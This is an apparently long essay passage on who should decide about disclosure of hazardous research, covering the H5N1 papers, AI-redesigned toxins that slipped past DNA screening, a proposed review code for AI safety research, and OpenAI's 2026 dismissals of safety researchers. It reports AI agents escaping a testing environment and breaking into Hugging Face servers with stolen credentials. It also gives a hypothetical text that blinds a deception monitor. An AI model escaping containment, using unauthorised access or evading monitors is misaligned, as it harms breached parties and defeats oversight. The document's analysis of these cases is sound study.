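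The makeup of the two panels probably matters more in explaining why the Geneva meeting disagreed with the board's first recommendation. Most of the participants in Geneva were flu researchers. Fouchier himself told AFP, "This was a group of experts on influenza research," and said that the broader scientific community should be consulted too. The American board had more people from biodefence and law. The WHO had also asked its guests to set aside wider social questions and find practical solutions. Still, the Geneva group had a good case against redaction, because US officials could not find a workable way to do it either, even though their government had endorsed it in December and had strong reason to make it work.

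Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board who voted against Fouchier's paper, thought that NIH officials had planned the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. CIDRAP News, which his research centre publishes, described his leaked letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar work and had a stake in the outcome. He also complained that nobody from frontline surveillance had appeared to say whether the data would help. MDedge reports that he saw the same conflict of interest at the Geneva meeting.

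CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson of the NIH rejected these charges. She wrote that she could find no comments from Osterholm on the draft agenda, that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance, and that the government chose the board's members for their impartial expertise. The members were not entirely free of interests, however. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted he had thought about whether a vote against publication might offend the agency that funds such research, though he said he had followed his conscience. But a slanted agenda can hardly explain the whole reversal, because Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full.

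The effect of who sat on each panel can be separated only roughly from the effect of what the panel knew, because much of the board's new information came from the two authors and other flu researchers. A panel with different contacts would have received different information.

### The countries that supplied the viruses

The experiments depended on virus samples from countries where H5N1 was killing people and poultry, and which had been arguing about such samples for years. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing its samples with the WHO. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia complained that poor countries supplied viruses for free, while companies in rich countries patented products that the poor countries could not afford. *Towards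 mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) presents Indonesia's position and describes the country as the hardest hit by bird flu, in both people and poultry.

Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses from its territory, using terms from the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which foreigners need a country's prior informed consent to use its genetic resources. If the convention applied to H5N1, Indonesia could have set conditions on research with its samples and perhaps on publication. Fidler doubts that it does, because the convention protects resources that a country has conserved and cultivated, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of this virus.

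In May 2011, WHO member states agreed on a compromise, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It asks laboratories that receive samples to collaborate with scientists in the countries of origin and to acknowledge them, and it links the sharing of viruses to the sharing of benefits such as vaccines. Fidler (2012) points out in *Risky Research and Human Health* that the framework is not binding. Fouchier and Kawaoka had also received their samples before its negotiation began. The supplying countries therefore had a fair claim to take part in such research and benefit from it, but little legal basis for vetoing publication.

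Countries such as Indonesia had a stronger moral claim, because a pandemic might begin among their people and their health services had the most use for the findings. Both reasons entitled them to a hearing. Some of their officials got one in Geneva, but the board that recommended redaction had only American members. To officials in these countries, redaction sounded like a plan to keep the results from them. If these countries' approval was necessary, the Americans would have acted unilaterally by withholding the details, even though they saw themselves as the cautious party.

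### The case for an electorate of experts

Despite this record, there is a strong case for letting experts decide. In the unilateralist's curse, a harmful disclosure goes ahead because somebody overestimates its value. The people who vote on disclosure should therefore be those least likely to make that mistake.

In the earlier model of a harmful step (V* = −1), a majority of five scientists is wrong 3.1% of the time. If five experts whose typical error is half as large replace them, each expert is wrong 2.3% of the time and a majority about 0.01% of the time. It would take 21 of the original scientists, judging independently, to do about as well.

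An expert panel can also include competent people who would never have done the research, which reduces the bias of polling only those who chose to do it. And it can be small enough to read secret material. The participants in Geneva studied both full manuscripts under tight security, but showing them to the general public would in effect have published them.

The calculation assumes that experts' errors are independent and centred on the truth. If all five have a professional interest in openness that raises each estimate by 1, their estimates centre on zero. Each expert is then wrong half the time, and so is the majority, however many experts join. A panel of security officials could have the opposite bias and suppress valuable papers. Osterholm's proposal to take technical advice from disinterested specialists is a sensible remedy, but the people who understand an experiment best have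 often spent their careers on similar ones. A panel may have to give up some knowledge to reduce bias.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The political philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts even when the experts are accurate. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others, but he argues that knowing more does not entitle those people to rule the rest. He replies to anyone who thinks it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

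Estlund argues that authority over people needs a justification that all of them could accept, leaving aside only unreasonable views. People can agree that experts exist and still reasonably disagree about who they are. He adds that any test for expertise may also select for other traits, including unnoticed biases. An Indonesian official could admit that American microbiologists knew more about mutations and still refuse to accept rulings from a board the US government had appointed.

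The board only gave advice, so it did not claim authority in Estlund's sense. Under the expert-constituency view, experts would do more than advise. If their approval is necessary, they can forbid a scientist to publish, and if it is also sufficient, they can expose everyone else to a risk on their own judgment.

No legislature had authorised the group in Geneva to accept a risk on the world's behalf. Defenders can reply that specialists often have binding powers, as when a drug regulator keeps a medicine off the market. The regulator's officials are appointed for their knowledge, but they have that power because a legislature gave it to them.

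Estlund allows that authority can arise without consent. If a flight attendant organising help after a plane crash tells a passenger to do as she says, he would be wrong to refuse, and refusing would not remove his duty to obey. Experts might have similar authority in the first hours of an outbreak. But the bird flu deliberations lasted more than five months, which was enough time to consult other people.

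None of this affects the statistical argument. A scientist who publishes against the advice of better-informed people may be reckless even if he had no duty to obey them.

### Who counts as an expert

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans ask who should count as an expert. Their field had already shown that people without scientific credentials sometimes know things that scientists need. Brian Wynne, for example, had studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated their land. Government scientists gave poor advice because they ignored what the farmers knew about grazing and local conditions. Collins and Evans thought such cases supported wider participation without settling how wide it should be, a question they call the "problem of extension".

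Collins and Evans use experience instead of credentials to decide who can contribute to a technical judgment. They include only people with contributory expertise, who know enough to do the work of a field, and people with interactional expertise, who cannot do the work but can discuss it seriously with those who do. They still give the wider public a say in the political part of a decision.

Collins and Evans's test would have changed who sat on the bird flu panels. A vet who tracks H5N1 in Javanese poultry markets has contributory expertise on whether anyone could use the mutation data, and Osterholm was in effect complaining that the board had heard from nobody like that. Judges and journal editors may acquire interactional expertise. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board, voted against publishing Fouchier's full paper. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) compares the dispute to the parable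 of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel about what it is. Extending the panel as Collins and Evans suggest would add people who know other parts of the problem.

Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans take for granted what the question is. Experts and officials usually define a public issue as a technical one before anybody else is involved, and people who care about something else then look ignorant. The American board had to say how the researchers should communicate their results. Someone who thought nobody should make such viruses at all had nothing technical to say about redaction, but this hardly showed incompetence.

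Sheila Jasanoff, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), argues that institutions help determine who counts as an expert, so expertise can't serve as a neutral test for membership. She also sees public participation as a way to hold experts to account and question how they frame an issue, as well as to supply missing knowledge. The bird flu case supports her first point. The US government and the WHO each assembled a group of undoubted experts, and the choice of group affected the advice.

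These replies show that somebody has to choose the question and the experts, and that expertise in virology doesn't qualify anyone to make those choices alone. Some people still know more than others about a given question. If they didn't, the Cumbrian farmers would have had no special claim to a hearing either.

### Informed deliberation and acceptable risk

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tries to combine expert knowledge with public values. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he rejects both leaving the direction of research to scientists and putting it to a vote among people who know little about it. He imagines a group that represents the different perspectives in a society. Its members start with their own preferences, revise them after specialists explain what various lines of research might achieve, and revise them again after learning what the other members need. Specialists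 then estimate how likely each option is to produce the outcomes the group cares about, and the members choose, by a vote if they still disagree. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when it does what such a group would have chosen.

A group like this for the bird flu papers might have included a poultry farmer, a nurse, a vaccine researcher and someone from a country with no cases. The members would have relied on virologists for the facts and decided for themselves how to weigh them. But Kitcher's group is an ideal, and real people have to work out what it would choose. If experts work this out, they are again deciding on the public's behalf. If officials assemble a real group, they also have to choose its tutors, and Osterholm's complaint about one-sided briefings could come up again. Even if the members are well informed, their agreement does not amount to the consent of everyone who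 resembles them.

Kitcher is right, though, that the decision needs more than facts. Somebody who wants the best expected outcome will publish if the benefit is greater than the harm of a pandemic multiplied by the added probability that publication leads to one. Suppose two panel members agree that this probability is 1 in 10,000. One thinks a pandemic would be 1,000 times as bad as publication is good, so she puts the expected harm at a tenth of the benefit and votes to publish. The other thinks it would be 100,000 times as bad, so he puts the expected harm at ten times the benefit and votes against.

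Part of this disagreement may be about facts, such as how many people a pandemic would kill. The rest is about values, including how to weigh a small chance of mass death against a likely improvement in surveillance. The formula is also open to dispute. Osterholm and the board both appealed to principles that are not findings of virology. Osterholm appealed to precaution because nobody can take back a publication, and the board appealed in its January statement to a duty to do no harm.

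Values also affect the facts that experts report. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Heather Douglas replied in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that similar choices arise earlier, when scientists classify ambiguous evidence. The Geneva report noted that neither bird flu study was designed to measure how pathogenic the viruses were. Anyone who said whether they were highly pathogenic therefore had to decide which mistake would be worse.

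Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth approximating. Officials can ask experts how many laboratories could repeat the work, how much sooner publication would let them do so, and whether surveillance teams would use the data, instead of asking whether a journal should publish. The experts can answer with ranges and record their disagreements. A researcher who rejects their answers should have strong evidence, since experts have real authority on these questions under the argument from error.

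Sometimes the experts' answers will be enough. If a panel finds that a paper would help almost nobody do harm, people with very different attitudes to risk can agree to publish it. This may explain the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper. Cryptographers answer a similarly factual question when they assess whether a new attack breaks an encryption standard. Fouchier's paper was harder to judge because a third of the voting members thought it would enable misuse and the rest were still uneasy. Somebody had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and the experts' knowledge gave them no special right to do so. The decision formally fell to the American health secretary and the Dutch government, neither of which was accountable to people in Indonesia.

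## AI-designed toxins and a code for alignment research: who sits on a review committee

In 2012 several members of the American board wanted to give the bird flu details only to approved scientists, but officials could not set up a system for this in time. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and their partners restricted access to details of a paper on AI-designed toxins by letting a small non-profit organisation choose who could read them. A code proposed in 2026 would have committees make similar decisions throughout research on AI safety. Under both arrangements a few named people decide instead of a whole profession, so outsiders at least know whom to complain to, although someone still has to choose those people.

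### Who knew about the toxins

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for the sequence of a toxin or a dangerous virus. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software missed them. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

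They had prepared the result as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, came to the workshop with the paper in hand and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this." They then had to decide whom to tell.

| When | Who learned of the weakness |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | A few people at the workshop, White House officials, and two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies |
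| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Developers of screening software, and selected biosecurity organisations and policymakers, all in confidence |
| July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, along with details of the fixes |
| December 2024 | Everyone, through a preprint that left out many details |
| October 2025 | Everyone, through a fuller paper in *Science*, with the rest available on application |

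Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* calls this a two-year confidential project, though the preprint came out after about fourteen months. The team worked confidentially with its partners on tests and fixes for ten months. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

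Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked early on whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. This test resembles the rule that gives a vote to capable agents, but the team used it to decide whom to tell. It works better for that purpose, because telling people something they could soon find out adds little risk, but it doesn't identify the people a toxin might hurt.

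It's hard to see what those people lost by being absent for the first ten months. The fixes were coming, the secrecy was temporary, and almost anyone at risk of poisoning would have wanted the fixes in place before disclosure. DNA makers outside the consortium had a stronger complaint, because only its members were briefed.

Deciding what to publish afterwards was harder. Horvitz's team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy specialists. Some urged full openness so that others could check the work and build on it, and some urged restraint. The team listened to both sides but made the decision itself and did not need anyone's approval.

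*Science* was in a stronger position than any of the agencies because it could refuse the paper. The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission as too vague to reproduce, and the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the authors had left out. The one outside party with a veto therefore pushed for more disclosure, which isn't surprising, since a reviewer's main job is to make sure that other scientists can check a result.

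### A gatekeeper in Geneva

The authors proposed that a permanent gatekeeper control access to the material. They took the idea to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which helped them work out the details, and *Science* accepted it. Applicants now tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

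The authors sorted the withheld material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences together with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the code. For each item, they asked how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with starting from public tools. This comparison let them publish a good deal of material they had cut from the preprint. IBBIS can also release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes.

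Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that most people with a reason to see the data should be able to get it. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they lack one. Anyone IBBIS turns down receives a list of reasons and can reply to them. This is more than OpenAI offered in 2019, when it chose its four research partners itself. Still, a self-taught researcher has to explain more than a professor does. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, treats this as a general problem. Its two main principles are that access should depend on a tool's risk and that security must be balanced against fair access.

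AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS a "neutral third party". IBBIS is a separate organisation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, launched it in 2024 with headquarters in Geneva, according to NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science*. But the paper's authors chose IBBIS to run the access programme, and one of them, Alexanian, worked there. Microsoft, which employed two of the other authors, gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity.

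Nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated an applicant unfairly. The endowment may even help, because an organisation with permanent funds has less reason to please its donor than one that must ask for money every year. The ties would matter most to a critic who wanted to use the data to show that the fixes work badly, because that critic would have to apply to an organisation whose technical lead co-wrote the paper.

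IBBIS's power is also narrow. It decides who may read the withheld material, but the authors and *Science* decided what to withhold. People who are refused access can argue with IBBIS, but no equivalent body hears objections that the sequences should never have left Microsoft.

The next team may not have to start from nothing. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes a consortium that is setting up a standing working group for such discoveries. The group is meant to coordinate the people who look for weaknesses with those who maintain the software. Both are necessary, and a standing group should be much faster, but its members will again come from inside the field.

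### A code for AI safety research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, approaches the matter from the side of openness. Alignment research tries to ensure that capable AI systems behave in ways compatible with human values, even under bad conditions. It often has to show that something terrible will not happen, and outsiders can't judge such a claim without seeing the evidence. In a small pilot, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The proposed code would have researchers register their plans and release their code, data and models, unless release would be dangerous or would give away trade secrets. It sets out four levels of disclosure:

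- **L0, public.** Researchers release code, data, evaluation methods and overall results.
- **L1, public with redactions.** They remove the prompts, model weights or attack details that could help someone do harm, and log the reason.
- **L2, controlled access.** They share sensitive material with vetted outsiders who want to repeat or attack the work.
- **L3, delayed release.** They announce at once that they are holding something back and why, and release it when the risk has fallen or defences exist.

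The toxins preprint was roughly at L1, and the IBBIS scheme is at L2. None of the levels fits the first ten months, when the team kept even the existence of the weakness from the public. L3 comes closest, but after an announcement in October 2023 the wrong people would have known where to look. A code for such findings would need to allow a short period of complete secrecy while someone prepares a fix.

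Navaie worries that researchers could call a result hazardous because it is inconvenient. Each restriction therefore has to go through a committee of at least three: the principal investigator, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study, and an outside expert in the subject. In a company or research institute, the internal safety team may replace the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary.

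The code bases the level of scrutiny on what the researchers claim. Its four tiers cover exploratory ideas (T0), ordinary research claims (T1), claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures (T2), and claims that someone will use to justify deployment or a policy decision (T3). At T2 and T3, a named external reviewer must take part even if the safety team has replaced the outside expert. T3 also requires a formal body with standing members and minutes, modelled on the institutional review boards that approve experiments on human subjects.

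### One finding, step by step

Suppose researchers at an AI company build a monitor that catches AI models deceiving their users. While testing it, they find a short text that makes the monitor miss nearly all deception. They want to publish the monitor but withhold the text.

The lab first has to label its claim. A method for reducing deception belongs in T2, or in T3 if the lab cites it as a reason to release a product. Labelling it T1 could let the lab avoid the external reviewer, though a journal editor or peer reviewer could object to the label. Navaie also wants a lottery to pick some claims for independent checking, partly to discourage labs from understating their claims. But the lottery draws only from T2 and T3 claims, so it would miss one labelled T1. Random audits of accepted papers might still catch it.

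The committee then meets. The lead researcher has a seat, and the company's safety team fills the expert's seat because only staff know how the monitor works. The third member is a safety researcher from a university, who can apparently serve as both the independent reviewer and the named external one. Two of the three members are therefore insiders. At T1 all three could be employees, since a colleague from another project counts as "unaffiliated with the study". Only the members can object at this stage, because nobody else knows the committee exists.

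They fill in a template with five parts:

1. The threat model: someone could use the text to hide a model's deception from any company that relies on the monitor.
2. How plausible and how serious the harm is: likely enough, but limited while few companies use the monitor.
3. What could reduce it: the researchers expect to retrain the monitor within six months.
4. The level of disclosure: L2, so that vetted researchers can test the text.
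5. When to look again: in six months, or as soon as the new monitor works.

If they leave out any part, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. The university researcher could decline to sign, but the procedure has no voting rule, so it isn't clear whether one refusal would be enough to block it. The template also has no place to record what people lose through secrecy. Other companies' customers may depend on similar monitors and would like to know that a few words can defeat them.

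When the paper comes out, it names the committee members. They also sign an entry in a public log, which gives the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld and the date of the next review. Outsiders can then object for the first time, though they have to do so without having seen the withheld text. A rival lab could say that the restriction is too broad or that the threat model doesn't support it. A journalist could say that the committee was not independent enough. If the six months pass and nothing happens, anyone could challenge the continued secrecy.

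A challenge goes to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision. On a committee of three, at least two must be new, but the third could be reviewing their own earlier judgment. Requiring all three to be new would be simple and surely better.

If the researchers had wanted to publish the text along with everything else, no committee would have met, because the procedure begins only when someone proposes a restriction. The code also doesn't allow appeals on the grounds that a release is too open. It protects against labs that hide too much, as Navaie intended, but it would not have stopped the scientist who revealed the airborne virus at a conference. To deal with the unilateralist's curse, the code would need another way to start a review, such as giving any co-author or outside reviewer the right to call a committee before publication.

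Nobody has yet tried the procedure. Navaie tested a separate part of the code, a scheme for scoring papers, on eight well-known studies. A second person scored three of them and mostly agreed.

### Who appoints the committee

Navaie specifies who must sit on the committee but not who appoints them. If the researchers or their employer appoint the members, they can influence the committee's decision without pressuring anyone.

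Take a finding that would do good if published (V* = +1 in the model from the first section). Each potential reviewer has a 15.9% chance of wrongly preferring secrecy. If the company draws three reviewers at random, a majority will prefer secrecy 6.8% of the time. But suppose it can choose from ten candidates whose leanings it knows. It can then assemble a majority for secrecy whenever at least two of the ten prefer it, which has a probability of

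1 − 0.841^10 − 10 × 0.159 × 0.841^9 ≈ 49%

If all three must agree, the figures are 0.4% for a random draw and 20% for a chosen panel. Real companies know less than this about their reviewers, and many would not abuse their power to choose them. But a company could still get the answer it wanted even if every reviewer was competent and sincere.

Having reviewers sign their names doesn't correct this bias. Navaie expects named reviewers to think carefully because their reputations are at stake, and they probably will. But the reviewers in the example believe what they are signing. Accountability discourages careless or dishonest reviews, but this bias comes from how the reviewers were chosen. Appointing the committee before anyone knows which finding it will consider would help more. A company could also draw names by lot from a pool that somebody else maintains.

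Company ethics boards are one way to have reviewers in place beforehand. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that such a board could write a company's policy on dangerous information and review particular models and papers before release. If the company made the board's decisions binding, the board could stop a release as well as a restriction, unlike Navaie's committee. Parts of this have precedents. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and an internal committee at Google DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins.

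Other boards have fared badly. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had had an ethics board for three years when it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which drew attention to the dispute, but the board had no power to veto the plans. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other staff may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it.

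They consider making the board a separate legal entity with a contract, which would make it harder for a company to ignore or abolish the board when the two disagree. This doesn't settle who chooses the first members, and the company would presumably negotiate the contract with people it already found acceptable. IBBIS is similarly a separate organisation, but the authors selected it and Microsoft funded it.

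A journal, funder or government could make the appointments instead. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary risk assessment by developers of biological AI models is not enough, because they are under pressure to publish quickly, lack biosecurity expertise and have no standard way to evaluate the risks. It recommends formal oversight, since societies don't rely on scientists' promises alone to protect human subjects or to keep Ebola in the laboratory. Navaie likewise expects labs to hesitate to bear the costs of the code alone, and looks to journals, funders and regulators to require it. Whoever requires a committee could also name some of its members. *Science* had enough power over the toxins paper to do this, and a journal has less at stake in a particular finding than its authors do. But a journal's editors want papers that others can reproduce, so they shouldn't name the whole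 committee.

### Answering to people who were not there

Even an impartially chosen committee might include nobody who would suffer from its mistakes. Navaie wants affected communities, among others, to be able to inspect and contest the research record, which gives them a role after the decision. Objecting then can work against a restriction, since a second committee can lift it and the main loss is time, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous release.

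Reviewers also fear some critics more than others. A safety researcher who signs a foolish restriction may lose the respect of the colleagues who referee their papers and might hire them. People who live near a future attack have no such influence over the reviewers. Schuett and colleagues observe that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most. Naming the reviewers lets those people know whom to blame, but it doesn't teach the reviewers about those people's circumstances or require the reviewers to win their agreement.

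Accountability can make up for the absence of outsiders on a review committee when everyone's interests align. An outsider on the toxins team in 2023, for example, would probably have agreed to keep quiet until the fixes were ready. Accountability is a poorer substitute when reviewers have to trade one group's safety against another's access to knowledge.

A modest improvement would be for the template to ask who would bear the harm if the committee is wrong and who loses if the material stays secret. The committee would have to answer both questions in the public log, as far as it safely could. A stronger improvement would be to give a seat to someone not chosen by the researchers or their employer, perhaps a lay member like those Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed in the 1970s to consider genetic research. That person would have had little to dispute in the toxins case while the fixes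 were under way, but might have had more to say in 2025, when the authors had to decide how much extra risk the public should run so that other scientists could check their work.

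## Employees and outside evaluators: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

A review committee can only consider what someone brings to it. Inside an AI company, the staff who test the models are the most likely to notice a danger, and they may discuss it with outsiders in ways their managers haven't clearly approved. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. One of them says the company objected to how he had communicated with an evaluator, an outside body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

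### What OpenAI alleges and how the researchers reply

The dispute followed a security incident. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any requests from METR or Redwood, another outside group.

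News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes, at second hand, the company's statement that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" confidential information. On 9 October OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the information, the recipient or the rule it said they had broken.

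The researchers had published their own account the day before. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, describe three quite different situations:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation | He tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them |
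| Mikita Balesni | Joint work with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the writing of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had asked IT to remove, and told the executive concerned within minutes |

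Korbak added on X that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. All three deny leaking a story about model designs that are harder to monitor to The Information, a technology publication.

OpenAI did dismiss them, but neither side has published the documents that would settle the rest. The two accounts of Korbak's conduct may be compatible, since a company can appoint someone to talk to an evaluator and still object to what he tells the evaluator. If Wang's account is accurate, she disclosed nothing to anyone outside the company, so there was no disclosure for anyone to approve.

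### Whose approval might have been missing

OpenAI's managers had invited METR in and given it a technical contact, so they had approved some communication with it. Korbak acted unilaterally relative to them only if he went beyond that approval. By his account, its limits were still unclear. A company that leaves such limits unclear shares the blame when an employee misjudges them, though an employee in doubt can usually ask before sending something.

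Balesni's case depends more on the difference between consulting people and getting their approval. He discussed his work with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported it. But they could have supported his effort to agree on common rules with competitors without approving the documents he sent to those competitors. Removing sensitive details was a sensible precaution, but it left him to decide which details were sensitive.

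If OpenAI and METR had agreed that certain material would go through certain people, an employee who passed it to METR another way would be bypassing that agreement, even if METR was glad to have it. This might also hurt METR, because companies that fear leaks may give its staff less access next time. Nothing published shows that Korbak bypassed such an agreement.

Korbak's colleagues could also have had a claim to be asked, since a leak can damage work they share. But they don't all hold the same view. The tally of GPT-2's builders in 2019 counted OpenAI as one vote, whereas in 2026, according to Korbak et al., 394 of its employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for slowing AI development. The signatures show that the company's official position can't be taken as the view of its staff. They don't show how many of the signers would have backed Korbak, since someone can want both slower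 development and strict confidentiality.

Nobody asked the public whether to share information with METR or withhold it. The public had an interest in an accurate report, and letting METR learn more about an incident it was already investigating probably posed little risk to the public. The risk could have been greater if the material included a method of attack. Outsiders don't know what Korbak sent, so they can't tell whether it did.

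### What evaluators may publish

Telling an evaluator something is a much smaller disclosure than publishing it, because evaluators accept limits on what they publish. The limits vary, even for the same evaluator. METR described its terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, and again in its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The terms were different for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and different again for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for one non-profit lab under OpenAI's newest arrangements, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes those for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds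 Good Evaluators*.

| Assessment | The developer's power over publication | What the evaluator could reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, several companies, early 2026 | Could have material removed, but had no right to approve the final draft | A summary of the redactions |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | That they had to approve it |
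| METR, Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR, AI research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That it did so, and whether findings depended on the missing parts |
| Transluce, OpenAI, from December | OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models may appear | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
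| Apollo Research, OpenAI, four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

METR could share its main conclusions about risk in the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to withhold such information whether it feared a reckless race or wanted to protect its lead, so an outsider can't infer the motive from the redaction.

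METR's right to reveal that redactions affected its findings is valuable because readers then know to be careful, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September against relying on such private judgments, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might escape human control. Her objection is hard to answer for now, because AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the broad agreement among accountants on how to check accounts, which lets an auditor certify them in a few lines.

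Evaluators may also hold back without being told to, because companies may soon stop working with an evaluator that insists on publishing everything. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed its early report, including an option for companies to leave silently, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. As with the toxin-screening software, this delay makes sense for a flaw that someone could exploit, but much less for a finding that a company ignored its own safety policy.

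Apollo Research has also agreed to publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip and may encourage staff to speak candidly, since a careless remark won't be published. But when an employee's word is the only evidence of a problem, the rule lets OpenAI keep the substance out of the report.

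The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or narrow its access. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that Anthropic had begun to give METR such access. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside OpenAI. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

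OpenAI did not drop METR, but the access it offers appears narrower than it promised. Transluce says the access it has received is not comparable to "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused this shortfall.

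One of Transluce's terms does reduce management's control. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over redactions there. The committee can therefore see whether managers removed something important. Transluce still has no right to approve or refuse a model's release, so it can inform the people who decide but is not part of the constituency.

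### What whistleblower law protects

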